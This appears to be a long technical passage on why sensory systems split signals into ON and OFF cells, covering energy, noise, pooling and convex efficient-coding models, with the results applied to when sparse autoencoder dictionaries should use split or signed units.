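Besides ON and OFF cells, another option is a U-shaped cell, or U-cell, which fires when s is very high or very low and is silent in between. On its own, it cannot distinguish the two extremes. A similar problem would arise with the chick's combined cells if a reader only counted their spikes. Adding an ON cell with its threshold in the middle resolves the ambiguity.

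Together, the two cells divide the stimuli into four regions instead of three:

- in the lowest quarter, only the U-cell fires;
- in the second quarter, neither cell fires;
- in the third quarter, only the ON cell fires;
- in the highest quarter, both cells fire.

At high rates this gives log₂(4) = 2 bits, 26% more than either of the other pairs. Two U-cells would therefore be the best choice if peak rate were the only limit, but they use more spikes. Each cell fires for half of all stimuli, so the total is R spikes per window, compared with 2R/3 for the ON–OFF pair. With R = 10, the U-cells carry 0.2 bits per spike and the ON–OFF pair about 0.24. Gjorgjieva and colleagues found that the ON–OFF pair kept the highest information per spike, and that two U-cells did no better than a U-cell and an ON cell.

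### Reading the cells with a weighted sum

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the spikes are to interpret. A downstream neuron may do little more than compute a weighted sum of the spike counts. Gjorgjieva and colleagues therefore asked how accurately the best weighted sum could recover s. They measured accuracy as a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of s divided by the mean squared error of the estimate.

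By this standard, the ON–OFF pair did better under either limit, by up to 40% when the limit was on average firing. To reach the best achievable quality, the ON–ON pair needed 4 times as many spikes as the ON–OFF pair when stimuli followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and 10 times as many when they followed a Laplace distribution.

A rough calculation shows why the factors are so large. With little noise, the two thresholds that minimise squared error leave 27% of a Gaussian distribution in each tail. An ON–OFF pair fires only in the tails, so one of its cells is firing for 54% of stimuli. In the ON–ON pair, the high-threshold cell fires for 27% and the low-threshold cell for 73%, which adds up to 100%. The ON–ON pair therefore pays twice:

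1. At the same peak rate, it uses 1/0.54 = 1.85 times as many spikes.
2. Every firing cell adds random variation to the sum, so the ON–ON pair also has 1.85 times as much noise. To bring the noise down to the ON–OFF level, it must raise its peak rate by another factor of 1.85.

The product is about 3.4. For a Laplace distribution, the tails together hold only 37% of stimuli, and the same steps give about 7.4. These estimates are already close to factors of 4 and 10, although they omit the full optimisation's adjustment of the thresholds to the noise.

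The advantage persisted when the stimulus changed over time. Gjorgjieva and colleagues passed a slowly varying signal through a filter resembling the retina's and reconstructed the signal from the spikes. The ON–OFF pair's signal-to-noise ratio was up to 51% higher at the same average rate, and the pair needed up to 4.5 times fewer spikes for the same reconstruction quality.

This result seems the closest one to a dictionary because an SAE's decoder is also a weighted sum, but an SAE's activations contain no spike noise. In 2019, Gjorgjieva and colleagues showed that without noise, every mixture of ON and OFF cells allows an equally accurate weighted sum if the constant added at the end is adjusted. In a dictionary, the fixed vector b can serve as that constant. The ON–OFF advantage in accuracy therefore does not carry over, though the advantage in firing rate still could.

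### Rare events of either sign

Splitting saves the most energy when s is nearly always at its resting value and occasionally rises above or falls below it. Gjorgjieva and colleagues give the example of an animal moving across a still background. Almost every point in the image keeps the same brightness, except at the animal's front and back edges, where the light suddenly rises or falls.

They reduced this situation to three stimulus values, −1, 0 and +1, where −1 and +1 each have a small probability p. If p = 0.01, the ON–OFF pair averages 0.02R spikes per window, because it can stay silent at 0. An ON cell can signal −1 only by going silent, so it must fire at 0. With two ON cells, the low-threshold cell therefore fires in 99% of windows and the high-threshold cell in 1%, for a total average of R. That is 50 times as many spikes as the ON–OFF pair, and the ratio, 1/(2p), grows without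 limit as p approaches 0.

If the budget is too small for that much firing, the ON–ON pair does best by ignoring the −1 events. With p = 0.01, reporting all three values perfectly conveys 0.16 bits per window, while reporting only the +1 events conveys 0.08, so the ON–OFF pair transmits twice as much information. Gjorgjieva and colleagues found that for events this rare, the twofold advantage holds over roughly a hundredfold range of average rates.

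These figures assume that small fluctuations around rest do not matter. The three-valued case is therefore an extreme, because animals do respond to some of these fluctuations. People, for example, can see contrasts below 1%. The figures also assume that both signs are equally common, which is easier to defend. Raw light intensities are lopsided, but sensory cells respond mainly to changes, and increases and decreases tend to balance over time.

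Pressure in ordinary text is distributed much like this three-valued stimulus. Nearly every token resembles the invoice, and a few resemble the gauge or the tyre. A variable that departs from rest in only one direction would gain nothing from splitting, because its second cell would never fire.

### Larger populations

Many sensory neurons may respond to the same variable, so in 2019 Gjorgjieva and colleagues extended the model to N cells. With a limit on the peak rate, they proved that every mixture of ON and OFF cells can carry the same information, from all ON to all OFF:

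I = log₂(1 + N·e⁻ᴴ), where H = −[(1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q ln q]/(1 − q).

Without noise, H is 0 and the information is log₂(N + 1), because N thresholds create N + 1 regions. The proof assumes that every ON threshold is higher than every OFF threshold. In simulations with up to ten cells, no arrangement did better, but there is no general proof.

Mixtures still differ in cost. In a large population with reliable cells, if a fraction α are OFF cells, the average number of spikes per cell is

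r = R·[α² + (1 − α)²]/2.

This equals R/2 when all the cells are ON and R/4 when half are OFF. If the thresholds of an all-ON population are spread evenly over the stimuli, the average cell fires for half of them. In an equal mixture, the ON cells cover only the upper half and the OFF cells only the lower half, so the average cell fires for a quarter. The saving shrinks as noise increases, and nearly disappears when R is so low that the whole population would produce far less than one spike per window even if the stimulus were on the firing side of every cell's threshold.

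Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva (2022), in *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli*, extended both findings to any form of spiking noise and to response curves with any number of steps. If all the cells have the same maximal rate, an equal mixture still uses the least energy. If the rates differ, the cells with the highest maximal rates should have the most extreme thresholds, so that they fire least often.

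ON and OFF cells are often not equally common, as they would be if maximising information per spike were all that mattered. The 2019 paper lists more OFF than ON cells in insect vision and temperature sensing, and more ON than OFF in mammalian touch. One possible explanation is that the cells' responses are read out as a weighted sum. With this readout, the most accurate mixture contains more OFF cells when the stimulus distribution has a longer negative tail. With R = 1 and 100 cells, the best share of OFF cells was 50% for a symmetric distribution, 66% when the negative tail was twice as long as the positive one, and 75% when it was four times as long. This fits the excess of dark contrasts in natural scenes only loosely, because the model's cells all encode the same number, whereas neighbouring ganglion cells respond to light from different places.

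The models also assume that cells are silent at rest. Gjorgjieva and colleagues checked that two cells still carry equal information when they fire spontaneously, but this does not show that the saving in spikes remains. The guinea pig's ON cells fire 18 spikes per second when nothing changes, using energy that the ideal ON–OFF pair would save. Noise that enters before the two cells, and so affects both, also changes the figures, usually in favour of splitting.

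### Cells that cannot fire negatively

Every system in these comparisons consists of cells whose output is zero or positive, which is a fair restriction in biology. Even neurons that use a continuously varying voltage instead of spikes communicate by releasing transmitter, and the rate of release cannot be negative (*Neurons as Detectors of Coherent Sets in Sensory Dynamics*, 2025). Artificial spiking neurons have the same restriction, so Qayyum, Bu and colleagues (2026) split filtered images into ON and OFF channels in *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks*. This doubled the width of the network's input and the number of parameters in its first layer.

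The comparison therefore did not include a signed unit. Such a cell would emit positive spikes when s is above the ON threshold, negative spikes when s is below the OFF threshold, and nothing in between. Because the two cells in the best ON–OFF pair never fire in the same window, this single cell could reproduce every response of the pair with the same probabilities. It would carry the same information with the same number of spikes at every noise level, using one cell instead of two.

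Suppose that out of 100 tokens, one has a coordinate of +2 on the pressure axis, one has −1.5, and the other 98 have 0. The table compares three ways a dictionary can represent these coordinates exactly. The first uses a single rectified unit that outputs the coordinate plus 1.5, with b shifted to compensate. Like an ON cell that fires at rest, this unit is active even when the coordinate is 0.

| Design | Entries used | Tokens on which a unit is active | Sum of activation sizes |
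|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified unit with a baseline of 1.5 | 1 | 99 | 150.5 |
| Split pair | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| One signed unit | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |

The energy argument is a strong reason to prefer the split pair to the unit with a baseline, but it gives no reason to prefer the pair to the signed unit. A sparsity penalty would also push training toward the split pair and away from the unit with a baseline.

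## How noise and pooling change the case

The main calculations for two cells assume that all the randomness is in the spikes. Real cells also receive a noisy signal, and many add up a large number of inputs before they respond. Input noise and pooling both tend to favour splitting, sometimes by much more than the energy figures above. But much of the benefit comes from the dead zone around rest, which a signed unit can also have.

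### Noise before and after the threshold

*Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise* (Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva, 2021) distinguishes input noise, which changes the stimulus before the cell compares it with a threshold, from output noise, which makes the spike count vary afterwards. Suppose an ON cell fires an average of two spikes per window whenever its input is above a threshold of 1.

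- **Input noise:** The stimulus is 0.9, so the cell should be silent. If noise adds 0.2, the cell receives 1.1 and fires. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 pushes this stimulus over the threshold in 31% of windows.
- **Output noise:** The stimulus is 1.5 and arrives intact, so the cell should fire. Under Poisson statistics it still produces no spikes in 14% of windows.

Input noise can therefore create a false signal, whereas this kind of output noise can only hide a real one. Adding a second cell with the same threshold and its own spike noise reduces the misses from 14% to 2%, but it does not help against input noise that reaches both cells, because both receive 1.1. Raising the threshold to 1.5 does help, since the stimulus of 0.9 then crosses it in only about 0.1% of windows, but the cell then fails to respond to real stimuli between 1 and 1.5.

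It matters which kind of noise dominates in real neurons. Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise in Neural Circuits?*, point to recordings in which spike generation was almost deterministic. Most of the variability in a cell's spikes would then come from earlier stages, and a model with only Poisson spike noise would have its noise at the wrong stage.

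### Shared input noise in the two-neuron model

Gjorgjieva and colleagues tested this in their 2014 model by adding the same Gaussian noise to the input of both cells. They kept the spike noise, limited the average firing rate, and optimised the thresholds and peak rates. For stimuli from a Laplace distribution, the ON–OFF pair carried up to 34% more information than the ON–ON pair, compared with 15% without input noise. The ON–ON pair needed up to 3.4 times as many spikes to send the same information, compared with at most 1.5 times without input noise.

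Noise changes the case mostly by shifting the best thresholds. It easily pushes a stimulus across a threshold in the middle of the range, so a response there gives little information about the stimulus. As noise increases, the best thresholds move outward, to values that noise alone seldom reaches. Both cells of an ON–OFF pair then fire less often. In an ON–ON pair that is allowed many spikes, the lower threshold moves so far down that its cell fires almost all the time, as also happens when the stimulus rarely leaves its resting value.

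The advantage was greatest when the noise had about the same power (variance) as the stimulus, and it shrank when the noise was stronger than that. It was also smaller for Gaussian stimuli, which have fewer extreme values.

With shared noise, a signed cell could still match the pair, because both members receive the same noisy number. It could not if each cell had its own input noise, because the pair would then provide two independent readings of the stimulus and the signed cell only one.

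### The best response curve depends on where the noise is

Brinkman and colleagues solved for the response curve that minimises the squared error in estimating a stimulus. In their model, the stimulus passes through a curve whose output must lie between 0 and 1, and a weighted sum of the responses gives the estimate. Noise can enter before the curve, during the response itself, or afterwards. Noise during the response is Poisson-like, so its variance grows with the size of the response.

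| Dominant noise | Best curve for one cell | Best ON–OFF pair |
|---|---|---|
| Before the curve | Shallower, so that it covers a wider range of inputs | Overlap depends on how far the two cells share the noise |
| In the response | Steeper, and shifted so that common stimuli produce weak, reliable responses | The two curves move apart |
| After the curve | Steeper, and centred on the most common stimuli | Steeper and closer to the centre, with little effect on overlap |

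These curves differ even when the overall signal-to-noise ratio is the same, so a cell that looks inefficient under one assumption about noise may be optimal under another.

For noise before the curve, the overlap depends on a single number, the correlation between the two cells' total inputs:

ρ = (S + cN)/(S + N)

S is the variance of the stimulus, N is the variance of the input noise, and c is the correlation between the noise in the two cells. If S and N are both 1, independent noise gives a ρ of 0.5 and fully shared noise gives 1. When the noise is independent, both cells should respond to some of the same stimuli, because a reader can average out their errors. Averaging does not reduce fully shared noise, so in that case the cells should cover separate ranges.

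In the model, whether the second cell should be ON or OFF depends mainly on noise added after the curve. A reader estimates the stimulus by subtracting the OFF response from the ON response, whereas it adds the responses of two ON cells. If an error of 0.3 reaches both outputs, and they are weighted equally, subtraction cancels the error and addition doubles it to 0.6. Brinkman and colleagues accordingly found that ON–OFF pairs are generally better when this noise is positively correlated between the cells, and ON–ON pairs when it is negatively correlated. The 2014 model has no noise of this type, so its result favoring ON–OFF pairs does not necessarily extend to cells that do.

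The retina may adjust its rectification as the main source of noise changes. The synapse between cone bipolar cells and ganglion cells rectifies strongly in daylight but is nearly linear in dimmer light. Brinkman and colleagues suggest that external noise dominates in dim light and circuit noise in bright light. If so, their model predicts stronger rectification in brighter light. This is a plausible reading of earlier recordings, but they did not test it with new ones.

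### Merging the channels afterwards

All these results assume that the reader can tell the two cells apart. Röth and colleagues studied a reader that receives only the total number of spikes. Their cells all had the same polarity and differed only in threshold. With two cells, separate channels carried 1.30 bits and a merged channel carried 1.01, when there was no input noise and a cell above its threshold fired an expected 2.5 spikes per window. With three cells, separate channels carried up to 40% more than a merged channel.

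The loss comes from not knowing which cell fired. One spike from the high-threshold cell means that the stimulus was high, but a total count of one could also have come from the other cell. If cells hardly ever miss, the total count is enough to identify the three regions, because they produce no spikes, one cell's worth and two cells' worth. Both arrangements then reach log₂(3) bits. The two arrangements also perform equally in very heavy output noise, because all the best thresholds are then the same.

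A short extension of the argument shows that merging is far worse for an ON–OFF pair than for two ON cells. Even if the cells are perfectly reliable, the total count is the same whether the ON cell or the OFF cell fired. The merged pair can convey only whether either cell fired, which is at most one bit, while two merged ON cells can still convey up to 1.58 bits. Splitting therefore helps only if the next stage keeps the channels separate or gives them opposite signs.

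Röth and colleagues also compared their theory with 148 response curves of auditory nerve fibres from 24 mice, which they reduced to two representative fibres. The measured thresholds gave about 99% of the maximum information. They were also close to the arrangement that requires less firing, out of two that are equally informative. With the other arrangement, the fibres would fire about 20% more. The match is encouraging, but the 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the information often changes little as thresholds move away from their best values.

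### ON and OFF cells that emerge from natural images

The models so far start with one number and two cells. Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, started with 100 model neurons and small patches of outdoor photographs, 16 pixels on a side. Each neuron multiplied the patch by a filter, one weight per pixel, and passed the result through a response curve that could only rise. Training adjusted the filters and the curves together to maximise

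information about the image − λ × (average firing rate), with the second term summed over neurons.

The constant λ is the price of a spike. Nothing in the objective mentions ON or OFF cells, but both appeared under these settings:

- input noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, where pixels have a standard deviation of 1 (a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels);
- output noise with a standard deviation of 2, twice the average response (−6 decibels);
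- a spike price of about 0.2 bits, which kept each neuron at an average of one spike per image.

The filters had a centre and an opposing surround, like those of ganglion cells. Of the 100 neurons, 41 were ON-centre and 59 OFF-centre, and the ON filters were larger, as in the primate retina. The neurons' responses stayed at zero up to a threshold near the most common filter output, then rose. Because each neuron covered only one side of its filter, the population represented about half as many dimensions as it had neurons. Splitting signed directions into pairs of rectified units requires the same doubling of entries, although the ON and OFF filters were not exact opposites.

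With less input noise, the filters shrank and the share of ON cells fell, but adding more neurons restored the balance. When input and output noise were both very low, the filters became small oriented edge detectors, and the response curves rose smoothly without a sharp cutoff. The limit on average firing still applied, so hard rectification in this model requires substantial noise as well as this limit.

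In noisy conditions, filters optimised for low noise transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image at the same firing rate, or needed about 50% more spikes to transmit the same information.

Like the two-neuron models, Karklin and Simoncelli's model did not allow negative responses. The penalty applies to the rate itself, so negative rates would have brought an unlimited reward. Their results therefore show when a population of non-negative cells divides into ON and OFF types, but not when it would outperform a population of signed cells.

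### Rectifying before pooling

According to *The iso-response method*, a review of experiments on how neurons combine their inputs, one ganglion cell can collect signals from tens to hundreds of bipolar cells. A bright spot and an equally dark spot cancel if the cell adds these signals with their signs, but not if each signal is zero or positive by the time it arrives.

Each of four inputs has its own contrast. The ON pool below adds the positive parts of these contrasts, and the OFF pool adds the sizes of the negative parts.

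| Scene | Four inputs | Sum with signs | ON pool | OFF pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even grey | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine stripes | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One bright spot | +2, 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bright area with a dark spot | +2, +1, −1, 0 | +2 | 3 | 1 |

The signed sum is the same for the stripes and even grey, and the same for the third and fourth scenes. The two pools together give a different pair of values for each of the four scenes. Subtracting the OFF pool from the ON pool recovers the signed sum, so rectifying first loses nothing, and adding the pools gives the total contrast. If the circuit instead adds the inputs with their signs and rectifies the result, its ON and OFF outputs contain only the signed sum, divided between two cells. *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina* makes the general point that rectifying separate inputs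 and then combining them is not equivalent to combining them and then rectifying.

Pooling discards the positions of the spots, and one pool alone is ambiguous because an ON pool of 2 could mean stripes or a single bright spot. The benefit comes from having both pools. Röth and colleagues mention related theoretical work suggesting that convergence can compensate for the information a coarse response curve loses.

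Physiologists test for early rectification with fine stripes that swap light and dark. The average brightness stays constant, so a cell that sums its signed inputs should not respond. *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina* reports that three of the four types responded to stripes as narrow as about 30 micrometres, a tenth of the width of the receptive-field centre, so they evidently received rectified signals from much smaller regions. The fourth, an OFF type, showed little sign of this. In primates, *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* identified small rectifying regions within the receptive fields of OFF midget cells. These regions matched the known wiring from cones to bipolar cells.

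Rectification is often partial. *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses to Natural Images* found that the degree of rectification varied widely between ganglion cells, and suggested that one reason may be differences in the resting activity of bipolar synapses.

A pool of many inputs also accumulates noise. Suppose one of 100 inputs has a signal of +2, the other 99 have none, and each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the plain sum, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, which is larger than the signal. If only inputs above 1 pass, the signal almost always passes, and noise from the other 99 passes about once in 25 trials. Setting negative inputs to zero is much less effective, because the positive half of the noise still passes and adds about 12 to the total. The protection against noise therefore comes from the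 dead zone, the range of inputs that is ignored. A two-sided dead zone, from −1 to 1, would work nearly as well and would keep the sign.

### Leakage between directions in a dictionary

An SAE has no spike noise: the same activation vector always produces the same outputs. Its units do receive something like input noise, because the directions in a large dictionary overlap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes how measuring an activation along one direction mixes that concept's own contribution with contributions from others. For decoder directions of length one, and ignoring reconstruction error, the coordinate along unit i is

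wᵢ · (x − b) = zᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)zⱼ over all other active units j.

In the invoice sentence, the pressure unit's own z is 0. Suppose an "invoice" concept is active at 3 and has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the pressure direction, and a "weekday" concept is active at 2 with a similarity of −0.05. The pressure coordinate is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which a dead zone from −0.5 to 0.5 removes. The same leakage would move the soft tyre from −1.5 to −1.3, which is still outside the dead zone. But if both similarities were 0.15, the invoice sentence's coordinate would be 0.75, and the pressure unit would be falsely active.

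A rectified unit sets negative leakage to zero, so positive overlap is the harmful kind. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) makes this point about small models, where larger positive overlaps make spurious activations more likely. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a dictionary may recover concepts despite positive overlap if its units have a threshold above zero or if it keeps only the few largest activations.

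Splitting a signed direction into two rectified units does not reduce false activations from leakage if the thresholds are equal. Leakage of either sign can activate a signed unit, but it can also activate one member of the pair. For example, a concept with a similarity of −0.15 to the "too high" direction has a similarity of +0.15 to the "too low" direction, so it can falsely activate the "too low" unit. The pair and the signed unit therefore make the same errors on the same tokens. A rectified unit does have an advantage for a concept with only one pole, such as Hebrew script, because it ignores all the negative leakage that could activate a signed unit.

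The two units in a split pair hardly interfere with each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two units as the product of three quantities: the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their activations when they are. In an ideal split pair, the directions are opposite, so the similarity is −1, but the interference is zero because the units are never active together.

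An encoder can also reduce leakage without a dead zone. Costa and Tolooshams show that its bias can offset the average leakage a unit receives while active, but not the variation from one input to the next. An encoder can also read along a different direction from the one the decoder writes. In their SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M, units that were often active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, yet each contributed little to the other's encoder score. This kind of leakage is predictable from the other active concepts, so a better encoder could remove more of it, whereas random noise can't be predicted and removed this way.

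The theory of shared input noise partly applies here. Both units in a split pair receive the same vector, so any leakage reaches both, with opposite signs. They should therefore cover separate ranges, with thresholds further from rest when leakage is stronger. A signed unit can also do this. Wieciech and colleagues built one that outputs zero between two learned thresholds and a positive or negative value outside them.

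The 34% gain in information and the 3.4-fold gain in spikes do not carry over to SAEs, because both depend on spike noise and on comparison with an ON–ON pair. Brinkman and colleagues' rule for choosing between ON–OFF and ON–ON pairs also depends on noise in the outputs. The advantage of separate channels in Röth and colleagues' experiments with cells of one polarity depends on it too. Karklin and Simoncelli obtained their clearest ON and OFF cells with heavy noise at both stages, so their result is only weak evidence about an SAE, which has no noise at the output.

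Even without noise, activations of opposite sign cancel when they are added together, as they do in the retina. This can happen, for instance, when someone averages a monitor's readings over tokens. Avoiding the cancellation does not require a split dictionary, because anyone with access to a signed activation a can compute max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0) first and pool the two separately.

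## When a single channel is cheaper than a pair

The two-neuron models of energy and noise compare one pair of cells with another, so they do not show when a variable needs only one kind of cell. Nervous systems leave many variables unsplit. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues derive a threshold for how often a variable that is never negative must be zero before it should have a single channel. They credit Sterling and Laughlin's *Principles of Neural Design* (2015) with the conjecture that sparsity determines whether to split a variable.

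### The cost of a pair

In the model of Dorrell and colleagues, a population of neurons responds to a single number x with activities z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative. The neurons can have response curves of any shape, but a downstream reader must be able to recover x exactly from a weighted sum and a constant:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + r = x

Among all the populations that meet this condition, the best one minimises

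average of (z₁² + z₂² + …) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …).

The first term penalizes activity and the second penalizes the strength of the synapses that read it, with λ setting the balance between them. Without the second term, the activities could become arbitrarily small while the synaptic weights grew to compensate. Sparse dictionaries prevent the same rescaling by requiring decoder directions to have length one.

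The problem is hard to analyse in this form. Swapping two neurons and their weights gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions usually fails to recover x. Dorrell and colleagues therefore rewrite the problem in terms of a similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the population's responses to every pair of inputs. The rewritten problem is convex, meaning that the average of any two acceptable matrices is also acceptable, and its loss is no higher than the average of their losses. Any solution that no small change can improve is therefore the best overall.

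From the equations that hold at a minimum, they then derive that every neuron's response in such a solution must be proportional to one of two curves, max(x − b, 0) or max(b − x, 0), for some split point b. (Here b is a single number, not a dictionary's reference vector.) They describe one step of this derivation as slightly non-rigorous, but their numerical solutions contain the same two curves.

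The population therefore behaves like one ON unit and one OFF unit. Let P be the average of max(x − b, 0)², and let N be the average of max(b − x, 0)². If the ON unit multiplies its part of x by a gain g, the reader must divide by g to undo it, so the ON unit costs

g²P + λ/g².

A higher gain makes the activity more expensive and the weight cheaper. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at g⁴ = λ/P, and it then comes to 2√λ·√P. The same steps for the OFF unit give 2√λ·√N, so the pair costs

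2√λ·(√P + √N).

A single ON channel is the special case in which b equals the smallest value of x. The OFF unit is then never active, N is zero, and the cost is 2√λ times the root mean square of (x − smallest x). The figures below omit the factor 2√λ because every design shares it.

### The threshold

Suppose x is never negative and equals zero with probability p. With b at zero, there is only an ON channel. Moving b up to a tiny positive number ε has two effects:

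- The ON unit's activity falls by ε (before the gain) whenever it is active, which lowers √P by about ε·mean(x)/√mean(x²).
- An OFF unit now has to report ε whenever x is zero, which raises √N from zero to about ε√p.

Splitting pays if the saving is larger than the new expense. A single channel wins when √p is greater than mean(x)/√mean(x²), or, after squaring both sides, when

p > mean(x)² / mean(x²).

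Dorrell and colleagues obtain this rule. Checking a tiny step is enough because √P and √N are both convex functions of b, so if the first step away from zero raises the total, every longer step raises it further.

When a pair is better than a single channel, the best b is the point where the average excess divided by its root mean square is the same on both sides. The paper writes this condition with mean squares in the denominators instead of their roots, which does not follow from its cost formula. The threshold does not depend on that equation.

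### A variable that is never negative

The numbers from here on are calculations from the paper's formulas, not results that the paper reports. Let x be zero with probability p and otherwise spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The non-zero values have a mean of 1/2 and a mean square of 1/3, so

mean(x)² / mean(x²) = [(1 − p)/2]² / [(1 − p)/3] = 3(1 − p)/4.

A single channel wins when p > 3(1 − p)/4, which means p > 3/7, or about 43%.

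| Probability that x = 0 | Best split point | Cost of the best pair | Cost of one channel | Saving from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.408 | 0.577 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.446 | 0.447 | 0.3% |
| Above 3/7 | 0 | no second channel | cheapest | none |

As zeros become more common, the OFF unit gradually covers a smaller range near the bottom, and its benefit shrinks to nothing before it disappears. Dorrell and colleagues saw the same progression when they added more and more zeros to a distribution and solved the problem numerically. The OFF neurons' range contracted and the ON neurons' grew until, at the predicted threshold, only ON neurons were left.

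Past the threshold, splitting can raise the cost substantially. If x is zero 90% of the time, one channel has a cost of 0.183. A pair that splits at 0.1 has a cost of 0.251, which is 37% higher, mostly because the OFF unit has to be active whenever x is zero.

The first row of the table may be surprising, since x can move in only one direction from zero. But if a variable is hardly ever at zero, zero isn't really its resting value. The most efficient arrangement then uses the middle of the variable's range as the baseline, with one unit responding to values above it and the other to values below it. For example, light intensity cannot be negative, but it is seldom zero in daylight, and the retina splits it around a local average.

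The threshold depends on the shape of the distribution of non-zero values, but it can't exceed 1/2, because the square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the squares. It equals 1/2 when the non-zero values are all identical, as with a concept that is either fully present or absent. For exponentially distributed non-zero values, which are mostly small with a few large ones, the threshold is 1/3.

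So under this model, a one-sided concept that is absent from more than half of all tokens needs only one unit, whatever its distribution. Nearly every concept in a sparse dictionary should meet this condition, because with about 64 of 16,384 units active per token, the average unit is active on 0.4% of tokens. We would expect antipodal pairs mainly for axes with two real poles and for the few variables that are active much of the time. Sun and colleagues found pairs among frequently active units, which fits this expectation, but they did not run the same comparison on rare units, where it would be a better test.

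### Variables with one pole and with two

The threshold formula assumes that x is never negative, so it gives a badly wrong answer for the pressure axis, where x can be negative. If high and low pressure balance out, the mean of x is zero, so the right-hand side is zero and a single channel seems better for any p.

For a variable that can be negative, the general version of the rule measures x from its smallest value. A single ON channel is cheaper than any pair when

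probability of the smallest value > mean(x − smallest)² / mean((x − smallest)²).

A single OFF channel can also be better than a pair if the variable is at its largest value often enough. The advantage of a single channel therefore depends on how often the variable is at one end of its range. Nearly all tokens contain no Hebrew script, which is the minimum possible, whereas pressure is in the middle of its range on nearly every token.

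The table compares the two kinds of variable with and without sparsity. The one-sided variable is uniform between 0 and 1 when it is not at rest, and the two-sided variable is uniform between −1 and 1.

| Variable | Time spent at 0 | Cost of one channel | Cost of the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0% | 0.577 | 0.408 |
| One-sided | 99% | 0.058 | no second channel |
| Two-sided | 0% | 1.155 | 0.816 |
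| Two-sided | 99% | 1.002 | 0.082 |

For the two-sided variable that never rests, the pair's root-mean-square activations sum to √(1/6) + √(1/6) = 0.816. A single channel has to add 1 to every value to avoid going negative, which makes its root-mean-square activation √(4/3) = 1.155, so the pair's total is about 29% lower. When the same variable rests 99% of the time, the pair's total falls tenfold, but the single channel's activation barely changes because it still has to output 1 whenever x is 0. The pair's total is then about one-twelfth of the single channel's.

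Sparsity lowers the average activity of a channel that can be silent at rest, but has very little effect on a channel that must stay active there. A single channel can be silent at rest if it encodes a one-sided variable, but a two-sided variable needs two channels for this. Sparsity therefore counts against splitting in the convex model, where Dorrell and colleagues added zeros at the bottom of a variable's range, and in favour of it in the 2014 model, which put rare events on both sides of rest.

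For the same stimulus, the two models rank the pair and the single channel the same way but give different ratios. In the three-valued case from 2014, −1 and +1 each occur 1% of the time. In the convex model, the penalty is 2 × √0.01 = 0.2 for the pair and √1.02 = 1.01 for the single channel, a factor of 5. The 2014 comparison gave a factor of 50 in spikes. Most of the difference comes from the readout weights. If the weights stayed at 1, the mean squared activity would be 0.02 for the pair and 1.02 for the single channel, a factor of 51. But when each unit can trade activity against weight, the penalty depends only on the square root of mean squared activity, which shrinks large ratios.

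Dorrell and colleagues say their result explains why dense retinal codes split a variable into ON and OFF channels while sparse cortical codes do not. The explanation is plausible for the retina, but for the cortex it also requires that the variables cells encode depart from their resting value in only one direction. A sparse variable that departs in both directions should still be split. The paper supports its theory with simulations, not with cortical recordings.

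### What the assumptions leave out

Dorrell and colleagues penalised squared activity for mathematical convenience. Some biological evidence supports a penalty that rises faster than the firing rate. According to Sterling and Laughlin, an axon's diameter rises in proportion to its spike rate, and its volume and energy use rise with the square of its diameter. But this compares axons built for different rates. Within a single cell, Balasubramanian and Berry found that energy use rises linearly with the firing rate.

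The convex framework also covers an alternative penalty, the square of each neuron's total activity. The same algebra then makes the pair's penalty proportional to the average of |x − b|, which is smallest when b is the median. A never-negative variable has a median of zero if it is zero at least half the time, so the threshold becomes 1/2 for every distribution. With decoder directions of length one, an ordinary SAE penalty proportional to the sum of activations leads to the same average and threshold. If the penalty counts active units, the best split point is the most common value. All these versions give a single channel to a never-negative variable that is zero on more than half of all tokens. They can give different results for variables that are zero less often. For example, a variable that is zero 20% of the time and otherwise uniform gets a pair under the squared penalty, but a single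 channel if the penalty counts active units.

The convexity proof requires more neurons than data points, but two neurons are enough to reach the optimum. The best population contains only copies of two response curves, and one neuron of each kind can replace all its copies without changing the objective. A more serious omission is that the objective has no penalty for adding a neuron, whereas an extra entry in a dictionary of fixed size takes a slot that another feature could use. Any such penalty would lower the threshold, because splitting helps so little near it. In the uniform example, a variable that is zero 40% of the time would get a second unit even though this improves the objective by only 0.3%.

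In exact readout, the neurons have no noise and the reader must recover every value of x, however rare, so rare values can dominate the result. Suppose the pressure coordinate is +2 on 1% of tokens, −1.5 on one token in 10,000, and 0 otherwise. A single channel must add 1.5 to every value to accommodate the rare −1.5, and it costs 1.53, while a pair that splits at rest costs 0.215.

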